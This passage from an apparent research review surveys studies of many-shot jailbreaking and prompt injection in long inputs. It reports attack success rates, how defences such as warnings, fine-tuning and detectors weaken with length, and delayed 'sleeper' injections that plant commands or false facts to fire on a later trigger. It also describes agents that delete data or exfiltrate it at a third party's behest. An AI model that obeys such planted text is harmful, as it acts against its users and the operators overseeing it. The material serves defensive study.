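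Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation for the unchanged slope. They treat the model as working out which kind of text it is reading. It starts with some odds that the text is the harmful kind, and every example multiplies those odds by a factor *r*:

odds after *n* examples = starting odds × *r*ⁿ

They fitted a version of this model to Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The training lowered the starting odds of unsafe behaviour, but Llama still learned that behaviour when given enough examples.

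The two formulas give different forecasts. Under the Bayesian formula, if training cuts the starting odds to a tenth, the attacker needs log 10 / log *r* more examples to compensate, or about 24 when *r* = 1.1, regardless of how many the attack needed before. Under the power law, the number of extra examples is proportional to the original number, so the same training would hinder a long attack much more than a short one. Current data don't show which formula is right. Across seven models and a mixture of harmful and harmless tasks, the average fitting error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. More examples clearly help the attacker up to a few hundred, but any forecast for much longer prompts depends on the choice of formula.

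### The same curve appears in harmless learning

Anil and colleagues also gave the untuned version of Claude 2.0 worked examples from six ordinary question-answering datasets, covering topics such as logic, trivia and common sense. The probability of the right answer rose with the number of examples, following the same kind of power law. This is evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through in-context learning. If so, a developer who suppressed that mechanism would also remove a useful ability.

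They worked out how such a curve could arise in a simplified model. The model first condenses each example into a vector *v*ᵢ. One attention head then gives every example equal weight, so its output is the average:

*h* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

The rest of the model answers the final question using *h*. As *n* grows, the average converges, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The researchers did not test whether real models work this way. If they do, recalling any particular example hardly matters, since each of 256 examples contributes less than 0.4% of the average.

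Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family were more vulnerable. They had a higher α on many tasks and so needed fewer examples. In the illustration above, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 halves the number of examples needed to reach 47%, from 64 to 32. But in an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula with the same learning speed for every size fitted the results well on two harmless datasets, and the larger models were simply better from the start.

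The study did not measure long-context recall. The closest substitute is its comparison of model sizes, because larger models tend to do better on retrieval tests. But larger models are also better at most other things, including learning from examples, so the comparison is only weak evidence that recall increases exposure.

### Do models learn from the content of the examples?

If the attack works through in-context learning, the examples should need to show the behaviour the attacker wants. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 clearly harmful questions and repeated each experiment five times with the examples in a different order. Total length was the main factor in whether the attack worked.

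They first varied how densely they packed the examples, filling the 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples in one set, 512 in another, and 2,048 short ones in a third. Attack success depended mostly on length for all three sets, with a sharp rise near 128,000 tokens. If the number of examples were decisive, attacks using the third set should have succeeded far more often than the others at any given length.

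This result alone does not rule out learning from content, because a long example may teach more than a short one. Arora and colleagues found exactly that in small models trained on artificial data. Kim and colleagues' other comparisons are harder to explain away:

- Examples about a single harmful topic worked about as well as a mixture of topics.
- Harmless questions with harmless answers worked as well as harmful ones or better, especially on Llama models.
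- On Llama models, meaningless placeholder text also matched or beat the harmful examples, and so did one harmless example repeated until it filled the prompt.

A model can't learn to assist with a crime from placeholder text. The researchers suggest that harmless examples may teach a general habit of answering whatever comes next, which would still be a kind of in-context learning. But that explanation doesn't apply to continuous meaningless prose, which contains no questions or answers, so something about long inputs themselves must have made these models less likely to refuse.

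The content of the examples sometimes matters, most clearly in the insult experiment. The user's question is harmless, so a model whose refusals had merely weakened would answer it politely. To respond with an insult, the model has to pick up the pattern from the examples. Content also mattered when Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception. Examples drawn only from discriminatory requests failed, while a broad mixture of other topics worked about as well as examples about deception.

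The models' training may explain much of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training. It behaved as in-context learning predicts, with harmful examples making it more vulnerable and harmless ones having little effect. The instruction-trained version resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. Llama's developer had reported training the model against many-shot attacks, and the examples in this study came from public datasets, so the model may have learned to resist that kind of content in particular. Anil and colleagues, by contrast, used newly generated examples on a model that had probably never been exposed to the attack.

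In these comparisons, every prompt Kim and colleagues used opened with an instruction intended to undermine the model's safety training, followed by the filler and then the harmful question. The model may therefore have been following an instruction from 128,000 tokens earlier, in which case strong recall helped the attacker. Or the length may have weakened its refusals so much that the instruction was no longer needed. In the chain of probabilities, the first explanation relies on a high *R* and the second on a rise in *E*.

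The shape of the curves doesn't settle the question either. With harmful examples, attack success typically peaked early, at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. Kim and colleagues connect the fall with the general decline in models' performance on long inputs. That would fit the prediction that poor recall protects a model, but recall should then keep getting worse with length, and it is hard to see why attack success would rise again.

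### Defences, and how well the attack works on newer models

Some defences only change the prompt. In one test by Anil and colleagues, an attack with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time. Putting 20 examples of refusals at the beginning reduced this only to 54%, while adding a warning before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. Anil and colleagues did not check whether the warnings also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

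The difference between those two defences could be due to their wording or to their position. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested a single example of a harmful request and a refusal in different positions, keeping its wording fixed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without the example, 58.0% with it at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end, after the attacker's question. Putting the example at the end barely affected the model's scores on ordinary tasks.

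A protective example is therefore much more effective when it is the last thing the model reads. This may be because the model makes poor use of a refusal far back in the context, in which case better recall would help the defender. But an example at the start is also followed by dozens of contrary examples, and a model that remembered every example perfectly might still follow the majority.

Chen and colleagues also compared the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B when given the same harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples. The state at the end of the prompt moved steadily away from the region typical of harmful questions, and by 16 examples it was among the states for harmless ones. They interpret this as a temporary version of fine-tuning on the attacker's examples, although their derivation is a first-order approximation that assumes each example has only a small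 effect. The steady drift is consistent with an attack whose effect builds up over many examples.

Fine-tuning has also worked better than the original study suggested. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B, then trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some containing many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response. Before the training, 48 examples led to an inappropriate answer about 45% of the time on one set of harmful questions and 96% of the time on the insult task. Afterwards, both rates were about 2%. The slope of the power law became much flatter, and in some tests it disappeared.

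The model could also still learn a new task from harmless examples. Its accuracy on a pattern-matching task it could learn only from the prompt was essentially unchanged, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. So developers may be able to stop a model from copying harmful examples without damaging its general in-context learning.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anil and colleagues' result to their training data. In chat models, special markers identify the speaker. A service can strip these markers from user input, which forces an attacker to make up substitutes. Half of the attacks in the training data used such substitutes, which Ackerman and Panickssery think enabled the model to generalise.

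They also never tested more examples than the model had seen in training, whereas Anil and colleagues tested about three times as many as they had trained on. Their training attacks contained up to 49 harmful answers or 65 insults, and their tests stopped at 48 examples, within a window of 8,192 tokens. A flat slope up to 48 examples is encouraging for short prompts, but it is weak evidence about prompts of 128,000 tokens, a length at which other researchers have run Llama 3.1. For one dataset where some slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery project that harmful answers would resume at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

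Reasoning before answering also seems to help. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which can spend more or less computation on reasoning. Many-shot attacks got harmful answers less than 5% of the time. When the researchers put the requests in the past tense, the rate reached 25%, but in many of those cases it wasn't clear that an answer about the past broke any rule.

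Their arithmetic experiments are more informative about prompt injection. The models had to solve a problem and ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker had placed many examples of wrong answers. The attacker might want the answer to be 42, or seven times the correct result. Adding examples made the attack more successful, but for any given number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The models had no special training against these attacks.

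More reasoning did not always make the attack less successful. With very little reasoning, o1-mini often couldn't do the extra step needed to give seven times the correct answer. A bit more reasoning made the attack more successful, and a lot more made it fail. Better recall might also help the attacker at first and the user later, if a model becomes able to follow a planted pattern before it can recognise that it should ignore it.

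In Chen and colleagues' tests, most of the undefended commercial models already resisted fairly well:

| Model | Attack success rate without added defence |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% at its peak |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.0% with 32 examples, 39.5% with 256 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.1% with 256 examples |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% with 256 examples |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |

The paper gives Llama's 63.5% for 32 examples in one place and for 64 in another, so the exact shape of Llama's curve is uncertain. Still, the two small open models differ greatly from the others. The better-protected models also have large context windows, so a large window does not necessarily mean a high attack success rate. However, adding more examples kept helping the attacker on DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

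Many-shot jailbreaking is no longer the most effective attack of its kind. On the same requests, an automated attack that works towards its goal over several turns succeeded against GPT-4o 89.3% of the time. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

### Many examples compared with one early passage

These experiments link exposure to the size of the window, which gives an attacker room for more examples, and to in-context learning, which determines how much the model learns from each one. Suppose a model's recall were so poor that it could use only the last quarter of a prompt containing 205 examples. It would still have 51 examples, and with α = 0.5 and *C* = 6, the probability of a harmful answer would fall from 66% to 43%. The supplier's line appears only once, so it would have no effect if it were in the first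 three quarters. Poor recall thus protects users much less against many-shot jailbreaking than against a delayed instruction, and improving recall should make less difference to many-shot jailbreaking.

Adding examples also changes several things at once. The prompt gets longer, the harmful pattern gets stronger, and there is always another example just before the final question. The attack takes effect immediately, without a later trigger. Most of these tests involve jailbreaks rather than prompt injections.

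To isolate the effect of recall, researchers would need to keep the planted text fixed and vary only the amount of neutral text after it. Kim and colleagues came closest. They followed the same opening instruction with different lengths of meaningless filler, but they did not measure whether the model could still recall the instruction when it was asked the harmful question.

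## Experiments that vary the length of the input and the position of the planted text

If models recall a planted instruction less reliably in longer documents, attacks should succeed less often in them. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The model had to review a scientific paper, screen a résumé, review a code change, or summarise an email thread and draft a reply. Each document contained an attacker's instruction meant to produce a particular result.

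An attack on the paper review succeeded if the model rated the paper 8 or 9 out of 9. In the other tasks, an attack succeeded if the model judged the applicant qualified, approved the code change, or included the attacker's link in the email summary. GPT-4.1 approved 27% of the code changes even with no planted text, so the 30% it approved under the simplest attack is no evidence that the attack worked.

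Six of the attacks used hand-written text, ranging from a bare command to a message that claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a conference organiser. Two others used an algorithm to search for effective wording. The authority message did at least as well as the other hand-written attacks on all eight main models. With GPT-4.1, a bare command never got the attacker's link into the email summary, but the authority message did so 68% of the time. Since the emails were equally long, the model probably found the bare command but didn't follow it.

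The authority message also worked on newer models. Averaged over the four tasks, it succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 8% and 10% without an attack.

### Longer documents weakened some defences

Liu and colleagues also varied length on its own. They kept the paper, the attack and the model the same, and supplied either the abstract, the abstract plus two random sections, or the whole paper. These are the attack success rates they report, in percent:

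| Defence | Abstract | Abstract and two sections | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 93 | 98 |
| Warning in the prompt | 93 | 90 | 98 |
| Reminder of the user's task after the paper | 90 | 93 | 96 |
| SecInfer | 92 | 93 | 91 |
| PromptLocate | 13 | 19 | 45 |
| Meta-SecAlign 8B | 0 | 2 | 78 |

Meta-SecAlign 8B is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to ignore instructions in the material it reads. PromptLocate runs a detector, then finds and deletes the planted passage before the model sees the document. In the chain of probabilities, Meta-SecAlign lowers *A* and PromptLocate lowers *K*. Both defenses worked well on abstracts but much less well on whole papers.

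The last column is probably mislabelled, because every figure in it equals the study's average over all four tasks. For paper review alone, the study elsewhere reports rates of 100% with no defence, 100% with Meta-SecAlign and 56% with PromptLocate, which would mean that the defences weakened even more than the table shows. Results on 100 real conference submissions also suggest this, with rates of 100%, 99% and 87% respectively.

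These figures give no sign that longer input protects a model by making it overlook planted text. An attack can succeed only if the model recalls the instruction, so the undefended model must have recalled it in nearly every whole paper, and Meta-SecAlign in at least 78% of them. Poor recall probably doesn't explain the zero success rate of attacks on Meta-SecAlign in abstracts, where the planted text was easier to find. The added text in whole papers seems to have weakened the model's trained resistance.

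It is harder to tell whether length also made the undefended model more susceptible, because that model already obeyed 92% of the time when given only the abstract. The rate could rise by at most 8 percentage points, so a whole paper could have made the model considerably more susceptible without much visible effect.

Length doesn't explain all the failures. SecInfer, which has the model explore several lines of reasoning, stopped nearly every attack on three older benchmarks with short inputs. Here it failed even on abstracts, which are also short, so something else about the tasks or the attack must have caused those failures.

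### Short and long versions of the same questions

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, provide a better test of undefended models, because some of their attacks start well below the ceiling. They took 694 questions, each with a short passage containing the answer, and had a language model expand the text before and after the sentence with the answer. The long versions average 4,032 words, or about 4,900 tokens. They then ran five attacks on both versions. These are the average success rates, in percent, with the short version first:

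| Defence | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 → 87.4 | 70.5 → 75.5 | 76.5 → 73.5 |
| Reminder not to follow instructions in the text | 89.8 → 85.5 | 43.1 → 81.4 | 70.5 → 71.4 |
| Warning about malicious content | 85.9 → 87.5 | 51.1 → 80.4 | 64.7 → 59.2 |
| User's question repeated after the text | 61.6 → 52.2 | 29.4 → 25.5 | 32.6 → 27.7 |

Without a defence, text length changed attack success rates little on average, raising them for some models and lowering them for others. The averages include attacks that already succeeded nearly 100% of the time and so had little room to rise. But the simplest attack on Llama-3.1-70B had room and barely rose, from 37.2% on short texts to 38.5% on long ones. The success rate of a variant that used formatting characters rose from 43.4% to 58.4%, so length can matter for particular attacks.

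The reminder and the warning protected Llama-3.1-70B on short texts but failed on long ones. They protected Qwen3-30B less on short texts, but were not clearly less effective on long ones. Repeating the user's question after the text was more effective on all three models, and worked slightly better on long texts than on short ones. When the text is long, a reminder placed before it is thousands of tokens from the end of the prompt, while the repeated question is always at the end. Similarly, in the many-shot experiment, a single example of a refusal worked far better at the end of the prompt than at the start.

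*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports a similar decline in jailbreak tests. A protective system prompt worked well in short contexts, but in longer ones the model resisted less often than it did without the prompt. Defences that changed the model's internal state at every token remained effective in long contexts. Here too, better recall might help the defender.

One result from Phan and colleagues comes close to comparing recall with obedience. Under the simplest attack, Llama-3.2-3B answered the user's question correctly for 44.8% of the short texts but only 19.2% of the long ones, while it obeyed the planted command about equally often in both (79.4% and 78.7%). With longer texts, the model may have become worse at finding the answer but no worse at finding the command, or it may have become more inclined to ignore the user's question and do only what the attacker wanted.

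### Why detectors and filters struggle with long inputs

A planted sentence makes up a smaller share of a long document than of a short one. In the *LongGuard* study of guard models, Chen and colleagues separated this dilution from the effect of length itself by lengthening the input with either neutral text or copies of the unsafe passage. Detection fell by about 50 percentage points with neutral text but by only 18 with copies, so dilution seems to account for most of the decline.

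Even a command that makes up little of the input appears to influence the model that acts on it. Undefended models follow a command planted in a whole paper nearly every time. This may be because the command stands out from the surrounding text as an instruction, whereas a guard model has to classify the whole input.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, built a defence on this property. They tell a helper model, Llama-3.1-8B, to follow any instructions in the document and have it write a single token. They then measure how strongly that token attends to each token in the document:

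*s*ₖ = the highest value, over all layers, of the average attention to token *k* across the heads in that layer

The method groups neighbouring tokens with high scores, deletes the highest-scoring group if its peak score is above 0.01, and repeats this up to five times. The main model then receives the remaining text. A more forceful command attracts more attention from the helper, which makes the command easier to delete.

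The tests covered six tasks, with inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens and the attack at a random position. Without the defence, exposure depended heavily on the model and the task. Llama-3.1-8B followed the planted instructions 27% to 97% of the time, depending on the task. GPT-5 followed them at most 1% of the time on four tasks, but 13% when answering questions about research papers and 68% when completing code. With the defence, neither model followed them more than 1% of the time on any task.

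In the same tests, some detectors worked poorly on long inputs. The attention-based detector from Hung and colleagues flagged every clean document as an attack. It treats low attention to the user's instruction as a sign of an attack, and a long document probably draws attention away from that instruction whether or not it contains one. Another detector, Prompt Guard, missed between 50% and 99% of the attacks. On long inputs, Meta-SecAlign stopped every attack of the same kind on two summarising tasks but failed more than half the time on two question-answering tasks.

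Geng and colleagues also tested their defence on short inputs, where it again brought the attack success rate close to zero. These tests used different datasets, so the results don't isolate the effect of length. The defence can also remove useful instructions, because it doesn't distinguish them from harmful ones. With no attack present, it lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed from 82% to 71%. In 11 of the 13 cases where it did damage, the document contained instructions that the agent needed, such as the account to pay for a bill.

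The defence that Phan and colleagues propose selects relevant text instead of looking for commands. It converts each passage into a vector and keeps a set of passages with a high value of

−½ log(1 − *s*²) − 0.4*V*

where *s* is the similarity between the user's question and the average of the kept passages, and *V* is how widely those passages vary. A command to write an advertisement, planted in an article about architecture, scores badly on both. The average attack success rate was at most 1.6% for every model at both lengths. Against an attacker who knew the method and disguised the commands as text on the right topic, it was 4.8% on short texts and 23.2% on long ones. The filter keeps 40 passages of a long text and only 5 of a short one, which may give a disguised command more chances to get through.

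Relevance is also a poor defence against the supplier's planted instruction, because when the user asks for an invoice, an instruction about invoices is among the most relevant passages in the context.

Both defences may do worse against other attacks. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, found that many defences worked on some tasks but failed on others. An attack that rewrote its text in response to each defence got past many of them.

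### Harmful requests in long, harmless text

In these prompt injection tests, length had little effect on undefended models. Jailbreaks can behave differently. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, took 80 harmful requests from HarmBench and put harmless text on a related subject after each one. They counted both how often the model didn't refuse and how often it actually produced what the request asked for. The second is the attack success rate:

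| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% |

Gemini's increase is only about five requests out of 80, but Llama's rate more than doubled. Mistral refused less often as the text grew, but the attack didn't succeed more often. Shah and colleagues think the longer input also made Mistral worse at carrying out the task. In the chain of probabilities, fewer refusals raise *E*, while difficulty using a long input can lower both *R* and the model's ability to do what the attacker wants. The overall result depends on which of these effects is larger.

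The content of the added text also mattered. On Llama-3.1-8B, random web-page code had much less effect than text on a related subject. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model largely ignores irrelevant text, while related text draws its attention away from the harmful request. In Kim and colleagues' many-shot experiments, however, meaningless filler worked as well as harmful examples on Llama models. Their prompts also opened with an instruction intended to undermine safety training, and many were much longer, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

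The relative success of adding harmless text and many-shot jailbreaking varies by model, so a model that resists one may still be exposed to the other. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, many-shot prompts succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 29% for harmless text. Against Mistral, many-shot prompts succeeded only 12.5% of the time.

### Why the two position effects run in opposite directions

Liu and colleagues moved the authority message to different places in the documents and measured how often Llama-3.1-8B obeyed it:

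| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

The attack worked better when the planted text was in the middle or at the end of the document than at the front, except on résumés, where it always worked. Only code review showed a large difference. With 100 documents per task, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, so the difference on email could be due to chance.

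Shah and colleagues found the opposite for harmful requests. In prompts of 20,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B complied most often when the request came first and less often the closer it was to the end. A browser agent using GPT-4o also carried out harmful goals more often when they came at the beginning of its prompt.

The planted text plays a different role in each experiment. In *LongPIBench*, it is a third party's command that competes with the user's task. When the command comes at the end of the document, it is the last thing the model reads before it starts to write, and Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier, legitimate instructions are then less likely to override it. In the jailbreak experiment, the harmful request is itself the user's task, and the text around it contains no competing instruction, so the attacker only needs the model to attempt the task without refusing.

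Shah and colleagues point out that models usually learn to refuse from examples in which the refusal comes straight after the harmful request. A request at the end of the input resembles those examples more closely than one followed by thousands of tokens of harmless text.

A tendency to give more weight to recent text could therefore make a model more likely to follow a planted command at the end instead of the user's task, and more likely to refuse a harmful request placed there. Neither experiment tests this directly. Liu and colleagues, for example, did not move the user's task to see whether the most effective position for the planted command changed with it.

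Qwen2.5-7B refused least often when the harmful request was about a quarter to halfway through the prompt, but the attack also succeeded least often there. Shah and colleagues think that the model overlooked the request, and so neither refused nor complied. If so, poor recall protected the user, which a count of refusals alone would not show. With better recall, the model might have complied more often, or recognised the request and refused.

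The supplier's line is closer to Liu and colleagues' setting because it comes from a third party. After forty more turns, it is also far from the end of the context, and planted commands in code review were weaker when they were far from the end. The user's more recent request for an invoice makes the line apply, so the two don't compete the way a request to review code competes with a planted order to approve it.

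### Other explanations for a position effect

Moving text within a document changes more than its distance from the end. For the emails, Liu and colleagues compared positions in the first sentence of the thread, the middle of an attachment and the last sentence. A model may treat text in an attachment differently from text in an email, even at the same distance from the end.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attacks that try to plant an entry in an agent's long-term memory, with the attack text at one of five positions in or around a document. Attacks on Kimi-K2.6 worked far better when the text was inside the document than when it came before it, especially if it was towards the beginning or middle. GPT-5.5 saved such entries much less often, and position made only a modest difference. These agents had a defence that marks external text as untrusted, which might work better when the planted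 text is separate from the document.

In agents, an apparent effect of position can simply mean that the model never read the planted text. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed a command in the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool output of an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Success fell from 60% for the first output to 20%, 10%, 0% and 0%. This looks like a steep decline in recall, but the agent often finished the user's task before it reached the later outputs:

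| Tool output with the command | Trials in which the agent read it | Trials in which it obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 | 12 |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 |

When the agent read the command, the success rate was 67% for the first output and 57% for the second. The later rows have too few trials to show whether the agent obeyed less often. Most of the apparent position effect therefore comes from *K*, the chance that the planted text is in the context.

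*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) looked for a link between the length of a file and the success of an attack planted in it, using a coding agent with GPT-5.4. Across 15 files, attacks were slightly less successful in longer files, but the correlation (−0.34) was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.22). With so few files, only a correlation stronger than about ±0.5 would have been significant, so the study can rule out a very strong link but not a moderate one.

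### None of these experiments measures recall of the planted text

When Llama-3.1-8B did not follow a command on the first line of a code change, it might have failed to recall the command, or it might have recalled it and kept to the user's task. If the model failed to recall the command, better recall would help the attacker. Otherwise, better recall would matter only if it also changed how the model weighs the command against the task.

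PISanitizer comes closest to testing whether a model can find the planted text. It deleted 90% of the planted tokens on average, so its helper model located most of each command among thousands of tokens of other text. But the helper was explicitly told to look for instructions, so this result measures cued recall, and the helper was often a different model from the one under attack.

None of these studies reports, alongside its attack success rates, whether the attacked model could say what instructions the document contained when asked in a separate copy of each trial. Most of their attacks also take effect as soon as the model has read the document, so even a correct answer would not show whether the model would still apply the instruction forty turns later.

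## Experiments that separate planting from triggering

A test of delayed instructions needs a gap between when the model reads the planted text and when the trigger arrives. In September 2026, *Defusing Explosive Prompts* used the smallest gap, one turn, to compare immediate and conditional versions of the same attack in 896 matched pairs on AgentDojo. On the first turn, the user makes an ordinary request, such as for a summary of emails, and the agent reads a document containing the planted text. On the second turn, the user sends a harmless message containing the trigger.

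Both versions in a pair have the same malicious goal, document and tools. One tells the agent to act, and the other tells it to act once the trigger appears. The attack succeeds if the agent makes the tool call the attacker wants on either turn. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Model | Immediate | Conditional | Conditional, acting only after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
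| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0 | 19.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 | 18.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 16.5 | 14.6 |

The conditional version worked better than the immediate one on every model, and on most models nearly all of its successes came after the trigger. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which often acted as soon as it read the document. Immediate commands never worked on the second turn, so the extra turn doesn't explain the difference.

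Recall probably doesn't explain the difference either, since the planted text is equally close in both versions. The likelier explanation is that agents adopt the conditional command more often. An immediate command interrupts the user's task, and developers train models to resist such interruptions. A conditional command lets the agent finish the task, and by the time the condition is met, there may be no other task to interrupt.

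The results by type of trigger fit this explanation. Grok-4.20 carried out 59.6% of the instructions triggered by a closing remark such as "thanks", but 19.3% of those triggered by words describing a task. Closing remarks were the most effective triggers on every susceptible model. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' reminder tests, GPT-4.1 acted more often when the trigger came alone than when it came with other work.

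Training against immediate commands protects only partly against conditional ones. Meta-SecAlign 70B followed none of the immediate commands and 11.8% of the conditional ones, always on the second turn. The model it was trained from followed 27.3% of the conditional ones. The researchers think the planted text has become part of the conversation history by the second turn, and that the model gives more weight to this history than to a new tool output. Further training on conditional examples lowered the rate only to 9.6%.

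A developer can also screen documents before the agent reads them, which works no matter what the model remembers. At a setting that flags 1% of harmless documents, the detector Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7% of the conditional instructions, and it caught 87.8% after retraining on such instructions. The retrained version lowered the attack success rate on an agent running Llama-3.3-70B from 34.3% to 7.5%.

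Long documents make screening harder. The study's own detector scores overlapping windows of 15 words and flags the document if any window looks suspicious. If each of *N* windows independently has a false-alarm probability *p*, a harmless document sets off an alarm with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 1% and the 402 windows of a 2,000-word document, that is 98%. The developer therefore needs a stricter threshold for longer documents.

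### Are more capable models more exposed?

The researchers conclude that conditional instructions give attackers a new advantage mainly against more capable and better-aligned models, because these models refuse immediate commands. Results from the two Llama models support this, since the 70B model acted on the instructions after the trigger three times as often as the 8B model.

Qwen2.5-72B is about the same size as Llama-3.1-70B and refused immediate commands just as reliably, but it obeyed only 2.1% of conditional commands, compared with 26.1% for Llama. It did no worse than the 32B version. The Qwen models often called the planted text a phishing attempt, so they evidently detected it and declined to follow it. GPT-4.1 also refused every immediate command, and it obeyed conditional ones at half the rate of Llama-3.1-70B.

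The study also does not measure capability separately. It describes Grok-4.20 and Llama-3.1-70B as the two most capable of the seven models, although Llama-3.1-70B is older than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences in how developers trained their models would explain the results at least as well as differences in capability.

The results are even less informative about recall. A model that can hold a two-turn conversation can nearly always remember the previous turn, so *R* was probably close to 1 for all seven models. The researchers leave longer sessions to future work.

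### Trials on deployed agents

The same study tested nine commercial agents in August 2026, with 30 conditional and 30 immediate attacks on each. The user asked the agent to read a code repository containing planted text, then sent a harmless message that included the trigger. Eight agents were coding tools, where the attacker's goal was to steal data the researchers had placed there. The ninth was Google Assistant, where the goals included controlling household devices and deleting calendar events.

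Conditional attacks succeeded 43% to 83% of the time, depending on the agent, and immediate attacks at most 3%. With 30 trials, the 95% interval is 27% to 61% for a 43% success rate, 66% to 93% for 83%, and 0% to 11% for zero successes. Conditional attacks therefore clearly succeeded more often than immediate ones, but the ranking of most agents is uncertain. For instance, conditional attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen Code and 57% on Amazon's Kiro, which ran the same model.

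Most of the coding tools ran small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and a "mini" model in Codex. The rates may differ for the strongest models on the same software. The tests also used only one style of immediate attack, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

Researchers had already found delayed attacks on commercial products. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* cites several disclosures by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. In 2024 he described planted instructions that made Google's Gemini use a tool later, and others that entered ChatGPT's long-term memory. In 2025 he described a similar attack on Gemini's memory. Each disclosure shows that an attack was possible on a real product, but not how often it would succeed.

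### Planted commands and false facts

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of planted text and different places where it can remain until triggered. In what the paper calls a Sleeper Attack, the agent reads the planted text while serving one request and should do nothing harmful yet. The trigger comes with a later, harmless request. The benchmark has 1,896 cases with simulated tools, and a program checks whether the agent took the actions the attacker wanted.

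The attacker used one of three strategies. The first planted a command, and the second planted a command with missing details that the agent first had to get from the user. The third planted a false fact, such as a wrong product number. Each of these could stay in the conversation history, in the agent's memory, or in a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions that the agent consults for a type of task. These are the success rates for text in the conversation history, in percent, with an immediate version of the command for comparison:

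| Model | Immediate command | Delayed command | Delayed command with missing details | Delayed false fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9 | 74.1 | 18.5 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.1 | 42.0 | 54.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1 | 37.7 | 63.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3.1 | 13.0 | 3.7 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 3.7 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.3 | 40.1 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.3 |

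GPT-5.4 never obeyed a delayed command but used the false fact in just over half of the cases. It could therefore draw on text planted in an earlier request, so it probably refused to adopt the commands. The gap was even larger for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while DeepSeek-R1 obeyed commands more often than it used false facts.

False facts don't need adoption in the same sense, because the user asks for the action and the planted text supplies one of its details. The agent never has to do anything the user didn't request. In one case, a user asked Qwen3.5-Flash to remove a discontinued product from an online shop, and it deleted a product using a number that came from the attacker. Without the earlier planting, the same model had asked for confirmation before deleting anything.

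False facts are also easier to recall than delayed commands. In these cases the user's later request referred to a saved detail, which cued the model to look for one. A delayed command usually has no such cue. Comparing facts with commands therefore mixes a difference in recall with a difference in adoption.

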